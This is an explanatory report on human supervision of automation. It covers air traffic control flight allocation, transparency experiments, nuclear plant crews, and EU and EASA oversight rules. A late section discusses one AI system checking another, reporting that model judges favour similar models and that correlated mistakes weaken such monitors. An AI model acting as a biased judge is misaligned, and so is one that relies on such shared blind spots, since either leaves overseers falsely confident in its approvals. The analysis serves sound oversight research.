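In *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 133 studies of people working with autonomous agents. They found that researchers had concentrated on topics such as roles, delegation and shared understanding, and had paid much less attention to how teams change over long periods.

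### Sharing an airspace

EUROCONTROL's Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre is developing a simpler rule, under which automation would take complete charge of routine flights and controllers would keep the complex ones. The centre handles high-altitude traffic over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and part of Germany. For a doctoral thesis at Delft, *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control*, de Rooij (2025) studied how to divide the flights, mostly through experiments with the centre's controllers.

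Minimizing the loss function means giving each flight to whichever handles it better, the controller or the program. Complexity alone doesn't determine this, because a complex flight may be hard for both. The plan therefore makes sense if the controller's advantage grows with complexity, which is plausible for the simple, rule-based software that the Delft researchers have in mind.

The easiest flights are less useful to hand over than some harder ones. In *Towards Human-Automation Teamwork in Shared En-Route Air Traffic Control*, de Rooij, Tisza and colleagues (2022) recall a proposal from the 1990s to put flights that need no action in a separate group. It saved little work because controllers already give those flights little attention. The researchers concluded that the program should also take some flights that need active control.

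Controllers seem to agree fairly well on which flights are simple and which are complex, even if they would handle them differently. In one of de Rooij's experiments, controllers rated the complexity of single flights added to a picture of real traffic. Their ratings differed, but they reliably identified the flights at both ends of the scale. De Rooij concludes that the allocation may not need tuning to each controller.

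A bigger difficulty is that flights affect one another, but the loss function treats every case separately. If the controller keeps aircraft A and the program takes aircraft B, the two aircraft may come into conflict. In this "mixed conflict", the controller and the program each have to predict what the other will do.

In the right-angle conflict, both aircraft are again 40 miles from the crossing point, with B coming from A's right. The controller turns A right by 10.1 degrees to pass behind B, while the program turns B left by 10.1 degrees to pass behind A. Either turn would be enough on its own, but together they cancel out, because the closest distance depends on the sum of the two turns, counting right as positive and left as negative. The aircraft are still on course to collide, now in 4.3 minutes instead of 5, like two people in a corridor who step to the same side to avoid each other.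 In practice, the controller or the program would probably detect the other's turn and correct its own, but this takes time and extra instructions.

de Rooij and colleagues describe several ways to settle who acts:

- The controller resolves the conflict herself, or hands over her own aircraft as well so that the program controls both.
- The program proposes a solution. If this involves moving her aircraft, it should wait for her approval. If it moves only the program's aircraft, it could also go ahead unless she vetoes it.
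- The program steers its own aircraft around hers. This saves her work but rules out sharing the detour, which would roughly halve the extra distance in the right-angle conflict.

In an early simulator test, six controllers could hand individual flights to the program and take them back. They mostly ignored the researchers' suggestions about which flights to delegate. They also seemed to pay less attention to delegated flights, and de Rooij and colleagues suspect that these had dropped out of the controllers' mental picture of the traffic. That would make it harder to spot and resolve mixed conflicts, which involve one delegated flight and one that the controller still handles.

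One way to limit mixed conflicts is to give the program a whole sector of the airspace, but most of the controllers rejected this. They preferred to divide flights by how each one interacts with other traffic. In de Rooij's last experiment, controllers again preferred a scheme of this kind to a simpler one based on traffic flows, and it also brought small gains in efficiency. To reduce mixed conflicts further, the thesis recommends making the program able to give every instruction a controller can. The program should also be programmed with the agreements with neighbouring control centres that limit what a controller may do.

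The main argument for dividing flights rather than functions is that it keeps the controller skilled and involved. According to earlier research that de Rooij and colleagues cite, if a program detects conflicts in all the traffic and the controller only resolves them, she becomes less aware of the situation and resolves conflicts less well. If she instead handles some flights entirely, she keeps practising the whole job. It is sensible to expect this to preserve her skills, but a simulator test can't show what happens to them over years. Her practice would also be uneven, because she would handle few routine flights. She would still be responsible for all the traffic and might have to take back any of it.

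### Help that the operator's own decisions trigger

The arrangement can also run the other way, with the operator keeping every case until her decisions suggest that she needs help. Busy controllers sometimes solve an urgent conflict in a way that creates another. In one study, this happened after about half of the short-term conflict alerts that controllers resolved. IJtsma, Borst and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of a Decision-Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support*, built a system to catch these "self-complicating" decisions. It worked as follows:

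1. The system counted the pairs of aircraft that were due to come within 5 miles of each other in the next five minutes, before and after each of the controller's instructions.
2. It worked out how the count would have changed under four alternatives, which were to turn either aircraft left or right.
3. If the controller's instruction increased the count by more than the best alternative would have, the system recorded a self-complicating decision.
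4. After one, two or three such decisions, depending on the condition, it offered advisories for 30 seconds. Each advisory took effect after 15 seconds unless the controller rejected it.

Eighteen students and staff at Delft tried all three settings and a manual one, in the same simulated traffic rotated to different angles. The traffic contained nine built-in conflicts, which participants could resolve only with turns.

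The most sensitive setting, which activated after a participant made one decision that complicated their own task, was active 24% of the time. With this setting, participants created eight new conflicts on average, fewer than with the least sensitive setting or when working by hand. The software created three when it managed the traffic alone. The most sensitive setting also led to fewer conflict alerts than any other condition. Participants accepted about 85% of the advisories overall, but their workload ratings did not change significantly.

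Many complained that the system interfered with their plans. They often deliberately put two aircraft on conflicting courses, intending to turn one again later, much as participants in van Rooijen and colleagues' study steered aircraft into a distant forbidden zone. The trigger treated each instruction as final, so it counted the first half of a plan as a mistake.

The study's main measure of success was how few new conflicts participants created, which is close to what the trigger itself counts. Some of the improvement may therefore mean only that the system stopped people from solving conflicts in two steps. The drop in alerts is better evidence of a real benefit, because alerts appeared only when aircraft were about two minutes from losing separation. The researchers also left out two participants who had performed much worse than the others, although people like them might have needed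 the support most.

IJtsma and colleagues conclude that a system of this kind has to infer what the controller intends, and they expect this to be even harder with professionals, whose plans are more elaborate. Until that is possible, they suggest showing controllers better information about developing conflicts, or letting them decide how much support they get. If controllers ask for help themselves, the system doesn't have to infer their plans. But they have to notice that they need help, and they are most likely to miss this when traffic is heavy.

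## Supervising a machine that works differently

Once a machine is handling a case, the operator's job is to notice when it goes wrong. Its solution may surprise her because it is faulty, better than hers, or different in a harmless way. In the right-angle conflict, a controller who would turn one aircraft sees the program turn both. The program may be saving distance, or it may have the wrong position for one of the aircraft, and the turns can look identical on the screen in either case.

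### How much a surprise tells the operator

Bayes' rule gives the chance that a surprising solution is faulty. In an invented example, a program gives 1,000 pieces of advice and 2% of them are faulty. The operator is good at spotting these, so 90% of the faulty advice looks wrong to her. But the program works differently from her, and 40% of its sound advice looks wrong too. Then:

chance of a fault, given a surprise = (0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.4) = 0.044

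Only about 4% of her surprises are faults. The table compares this program with two that work more like her.

| | Works differently | Works like her | Works like her and shares her blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound advice that looks wrong | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Faulty advice that looks wrong | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Surprises per 1,000 pieces of advice | 410 | 116 | 108 |
| Faults among the surprises | 18 | 18 | 10 |
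| Chance that a surprise is a fault | 4% | 16% | 9% |
| Faults that look normal | 2 | 2 | 10 |

With the first program, the operator has to check about 23 surprising solutions for every fault she finds. After a few weeks, she could reasonably conclude that checking is a waste of time. If she instead rejects every surprising solution, she throws away 392 sound ones, some of them better than her own. With the second program, she finds a fault in about one of every six checks. This is a stronger argument for conformance than higher acceptance is, because it concerns her ability to catch mistakes.

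The third program is the dangerous one because half of its faults look normal to her, yet it surprises her almost as often as the second does (108 times compared with 116). She therefore sees little sign from day to day that anything has changed.

An explanation could in principle move her to the second column without making the machine imitate her. It would have to make good advice look sensible but leave bad advice looking wrong. An explanation that makes both look sensible moves her towards the third column. To tell which has happened, researchers have to measure her responses to good and bad advice separately.

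### Advice based on a wrong position

Faults in the data are hard to spot because the program's reasoning may be sound. Researchers at Delft University of Technology studied such faults in an experiment published in 2017. Radar shows air traffic controllers where aircraft are, but software can also use positions that the aircraft broadcast. Field studies have found differences of up to 7.5 nautical miles between the two.

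An error of that size can hide an impending collision. In the right-angle conflict, both aircraft are 40 miles from the crossing point. If B's broadcast position lags 7.5 miles behind its true one, the software places B 47.5 miles from that point and predicts that the aircraft will pass 5.3 miles apart, so it raises no alarm even though they are on course to collide. On A's Solution Space Diagram (SSD), the main clue is that B's forbidden zone points about 5 degrees away from B's radar position.

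The 16 participants were students and staff at Delft who knew the SSD well but had never worked as air traffic controllers. The radar screen showed aircraft positions from radar, while the SSD used broadcast positions. For eight participants, the two were linked, so clicking on a forbidden zone highlighted the aircraft causing it, and pointing at an aircraft highlighted its zone.

Each participant did four measured runs, in simple and complex traffic, with and without a fault. About 11 aircraft were in the sector at a time. Each run had four scripted advisories, and in runs with a fault, one aircraft's lagging position made three of the four wrong. Participants knew that position errors could occur, but not how many aircraft would have one or what kind it would be. They worked under management by exception and had 30 seconds to veto each advisory, but they answered every one in time. They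 also thought aloud, so the researchers could record whether they found the faulty aircraft and understood what was wrong with its position.

Both groups accepted most of the good advice and a lot of the bad. The group with the links rejected more of the bad advice, but the groups did not differ significantly in correct acceptances or correct rejections. The links did help participants diagnose the fault in complex traffic (p = .046), though this is modest evidence, given eight people in each group and many statistical tests. The more interesting result is that participants with the links diagnosed faults better without rejecting significantly more bad advice.

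The simulator's design explains much of this. Participants could steer an aircraft by hand only after it had received an advisory, whether they had accepted or rejected the advisory. Ten of the 16 used the accept and reject buttons mainly to gain control, then steered the aircraft as they liked. The accept button was above the reject button, which may have made it more convenient to press. For these participants, pressing "accept" could mean little more than that they wanted control of the aircraft.

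Others accepted bad advice because they had misdiagnosed the fault. They thought the broadcast position was off to one side, which would make the advice inefficient but not unsafe. They adjusted the turn, then had to give more instructions when the real error caused problems.

Acceptance is therefore a poor measure of oversight. A participant who accepts an advisory may trust it, may have misdiagnosed the fault, or may have understood the fault and be about to steer around it. Participants also rated how much they agreed with each advisory before responding. These ratings were lower in the runs with a fault (p = .019), so some participants probably had doubts that their responses did not show. To measure oversight, researchers need to know whether the supervisor found the fault and whether the aircraft stayed apart.

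The way participants searched may matter as well. Three of those with links worked out an efficient method without being taught. They first clicked on the forbidden zones near the advised course, then found the aircraft behind them. Two of them rejected most of the bad advice. The method would be easy to include in training, but two people are too few to show that it works.

Participants who had the links also used speed changes more, and the researchers suggest that the links helped them see solutions other than the one offered. Some were frustrated because they had found a better aircraft to move but could not move it in the simulator. A display that exposes faults can also give its user more reasons to disagree with sound advice. In the Bayes example, that would raise both rates in the first two rows, so the supervisor would gain less than the first rate alone suggests.

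### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad

Experiments with uninhabited vehicles, such as drones, measure wrong acceptances more cleanly, because participants choose between two plans and one is better by a known standard. *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016) reports an experiment in which a software agent recommended a plan and a runner-up for each mission. In three missions out of eight, outside information, such as what the commander intended, made the recommendation wrong. Participants performed better and trusted the agent more when the display showed more about it, and their workload and response time did not increase.

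Better performance can come from accepting more good advice or from rejecting more bad advice. Tatasciore et al. (2024) measured these separately in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*. In their experiment, 131 students each chose vehicles for 200 missions, weighing travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery, and allowing for conditions such as rain along the route. A program recommended one of two vehicles and was right 75% of the time.

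For half of the missions, the display showed little more than the importance the program assigned to each criterion. For the other half, it also showed bar charts of the program's calculation, including every condition the program had taken into account. When the program was wrong, it had missed a condition or miscalculated its effect, so the chart had a missing symbol or a wrong number.

| | Less transparent | More transparent |
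|---|---|---|
| Good advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Bad advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Correct decisions overall (calculated) | 82.5% | 86.5% |
| Average time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |

Over 1,000 missions, the fuller display would add about 38 correct acceptances but only two or three correct rejections. Participants still accepted more than a quarter of the bad advice, even though the evidence against it was on the screen and they had up to 25 seconds to look.

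Statistically, participants became better at telling good advice from bad, but they also became readier to agree, which cancelled nearly all of the improvement in rejecting bad advice. A rough calculation from the reported averages suggests that they would have rejected about 5 percentage points more of the bad advice if their readiness to agree had stayed the same. Tatasciore and colleagues suspect that people don't always study the extra information closely enough to check the advice. The shorter decision times fit this explanation, but a clear chart could also have made checking quicker.

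Other experiments have produced similar results. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, people accepted 94% of good advice with a more transparent display, up from 88%, but the display did not change how often they rejected bad advice overall. With that display, they also caught fewer mistakes when the program was more reliable. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, people followed an automated aid 71% of the time when it was wrong. An explanation raised their trust in the aid from 5.0 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale but did not change how often they followed it when it was wrong.

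The pattern has exceptions in both directions. Tatasciore and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people with a more transparent display rejected less of the bad advice. But van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, found experiments in which people with more transparency accepted more good advice and rejected more bad advice. So transparency can help a supervisor catch mistakes, but designers can't count on it.

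### Telling people when to be careful

If people don't look closely enough, showing them how confident the machine is could help them decide when to look more closely. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in the same experiment by also showing half of the participants whether the program was "highly confident" (right 90% of the time) or "somewhat confident" (right 60% of the time).

Participants used this information, but it did not make them more accurate overall. When the program was only somewhat confident, they rejected 74% of its bad advice, compared with 64% when it was highly confident. They also accepted less of its good advice, 87% compared with 91%. The label affected how readily they agreed but did not help them tell which advice was wrong. It also did not lead them to use the charts better.

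Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, also found no benefit from showing an aid's confidence, this time in a simulated task of avoiding collisions at sea. In a separate experiment, they told people beforehand which features of the situation the aid used. These people followed the aid more and performed better. Some of what a supervisor needs to know about a machine may therefore be better taught in advance than displayed with every decision.

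Warnings did not work any better in *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), where the system told participants to take their time and check the display carefully whenever their trust seemed inappropriate. Greater transparency improved their use of the advice, but the warnings did not, whether or not the system was more transparent.

Another idea is to show people the extra information only when they ask for it. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) found that participants chose the fuller display in 41% of missions, and more often when a mission seemed difficult. They did not choose it more often when a mistake would have worse consequences, and having the choice did not make them more accurate.

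In those two studies, always showing the fuller display did not improve accuracy either, although it sped up decisions. When the researchers pooled their data from this kind of task, the fuller display did improve accuracy. The effect is most likely real but small enough for a single study to miss. It may also differ between people, since *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) suggests that their ability to use the extra information may depend on how well they control their attention.

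All of these experiments have a limitation that matters for safety. Where the published figures are clear, the programs were wrong in 13% to 38% of cases. Participants also often learned immediately whether a decision had been right. Someone supervising a system that is wrong 2% of the time sees far fewer mistakes and may never hear about the ones she misses. If people catch a smaller share of mistakes as a program becomes more reliable, the laboratory figures could well be optimistic.

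### Experienced supervisors

Most of this evidence also comes from people who don't do the job. Of the 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, 12 used non-experts and only four used experts. The review found that transparency tended to help, usually without adding to workload. The benefits were most promising when people responded to a machine's proposals or supervised it with the power to intervene, and less clear when they only watched.

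*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports three experiments with licensed nuclear power plant crews, and van de Merwe and colleagues summarise the results. The experiments are especially useful because they used the same kind of expert with two kinds of automation. In the first two, the automation controlled individual components, and transparent displays showed its activity next to the equipment concerned. With these displays, crews responded faster to problems, detected more of them and reported less workload.

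In the third experiment, the automation ran whole procedures for the plant, and separate displays showed what it was doing. The crews got no clear benefit in dealing with problems, and they detected fewer deviations in the plant and checked its condition less often. Supervisors have limited attention, so reading about the automation may have left the crews less time to watch the plant. But the third experiment differed from the others in both the automation and the displays, so it's unclear which was responsible.

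Spanish air traffic staff have tried supervising a program that approached their task in an unfamiliar way. *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain* (Valle, Lema and colleagues) describes a prototype that relieves overloaded sectors of the airspace, mainly by delaying flights before they leave. Staff do this work a day ahead, one sector at a time, but the program let each simulated flight choose its own delay and worked on all the overloads at once.

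The staff were willing to accept this approach if the program treated airlines and countries fairly. They found it difficult that a single solution could relieve several sectors together, because they had to accept or reject it as a whole. They also asked to see its effects sector by sector, which is how they were used to judging a plan. This is a useful compromise, because the machine can use a different method and still present the result in terms the supervisor knows how to check.

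The staff did not think they would need many explanations if the program acted on its own. They expected to come to trust it by using it, as they had with an existing EUROCONTROL algorithm that assigns delays, which works even though it is a black box to them. The staff can't tell from a good record which of today's solutions is faulty, but they may be right that a good record is enough for plans made a day ahead, when there is time to correct a mistake. A controller with five minutes to resolve a conflict has less chance to correct one.

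They also found the explanations hard to access and too detailed for daily work, though probably useful for training and certification. However, the explanations came from a second, simpler model that had learned to imitate the program's decisions. Wherever the imitation is imperfect, the explanation describes the simpler model rather than the program being certified. This is a more literal case of the unfaithful explanations discussed earlier.

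### When another AI does the checking

Since people miss so many mistakes, developers increasingly use one AI system to check another. The checker can read everything without getting bored, but it can share the blind spots of the system it checks, especially if both learned from similar data.

For yes-or-no questions, it is easy to calculate how much shared mistakes weaken the check. Suppose a machine and its checker are each right 90% of the time, and the checker raises an alarm whenever its own answer differs. Out of 1,000 answers, the machine gets 100 wrong. The table shows what happens as their mistakes become more alike. The correlations of 0.41, between people and models, and 0.60, between two models, come from Shi and colleagues.

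| Correlation between mistakes | Machine's mistakes caught, out of 100 | False alarms | Chance that an approved answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 90 | 1.2% |
| 0.41 | 53 | 53 | 5.2% |
| 0.60 | 36 | 36 | 6.9% |

Without a checker, 10% of the answers would be wrong. A checker whose mistakes are unrelated to the machine's cuts this to about 1% among the answers it approves, while one whose mistakes have a correlation of 0.60 with the machine's cuts it only to 7%. The second checker also raises fewer false alarms, so the people using it may well prefer it. If they treat its approval as an independent second opinion, they will be much too confident.

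*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) examines this problem in language models. Its measure of similarity extends kappa to account for which wrong answers the models choose and how much probability they assign to them.

"Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight" found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for differences in accuracy. It also found that more capable models tended to make more similar mistakes. If that trend continues, developers will find it harder to get independent checks from other models as they come to rely on those checks more. But the paper compared existing models, so it doesn't prove that greater capability itself makes mistakes converge. The same pattern would appear if the more capable models had more similar training data and methods.

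A checker similar to the system it checks can still be useful. It may catch a careless slip that the first system would not repeat, or have information that the first system lacked, such as the radar positions in the Delft experiment. Developers should therefore choose a checker by how many of the system's known mistakes it catches, since its accuracy on ordinary questions is weak evidence of that.

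### What European rules ask of a supervisor

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
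- remain aware that they may rely on it too much, a tendency known as automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output
- intervene or bring it to a safe stop.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety laws.

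Article 14 has little direct force in aviation. The Act leaves civil aviation largely to the EU's existing aviation law, and its list of high-risk uses includes managing road traffic but not air traffic. However, the Act requires the EU to take the high-risk requirements, including human oversight, into account when it makes aviation rules about AI safety components. An air traffic controller would therefore encounter these requirements through aviation rules.

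The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been working towards such rules. Its 2024 guidance on machine learning distinguishes AI that assists a person (level 1) from human-AI teaming (level 2) and more advanced automation (level 3). It divides teaming into cooperation, in which the system helps the user reach her own goal under a fixed division of tasks, and collaboration, in which the two work towards a shared goal and can adjust who does what. EASA also asks developers to give users explanations that are relevant, clear and timely. In November 2025, it opened a consultation on more detailed specifications for trustworthy AI.

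Article 14 requires the right abilities, but the experiments suggest that some are hard to provide. A developer could warn supervisors about automation bias and remind them to check carefully, but such reminders made no difference in the 2025 experiment. Even if the developer displayed the system's reasoning, supervisors might still accept a quarter of its bad advice, and a button for rejecting advice would help only if they knew when to use it.

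To find out whether oversight works, a regulator would have to measure what share of faults supervisors catch. Routine operation produces too few faults for a precise estimate. At a fault rate of 2%, collecting 100 faults would take about 5,000 pieces of advice, and an estimated detection rate near 50% could still be off by about 10 percentage points either way. Developers could collect this evidence faster by planting known faults in a simulator, though supervisors who expect planted faults will probably look harder than they do at work.
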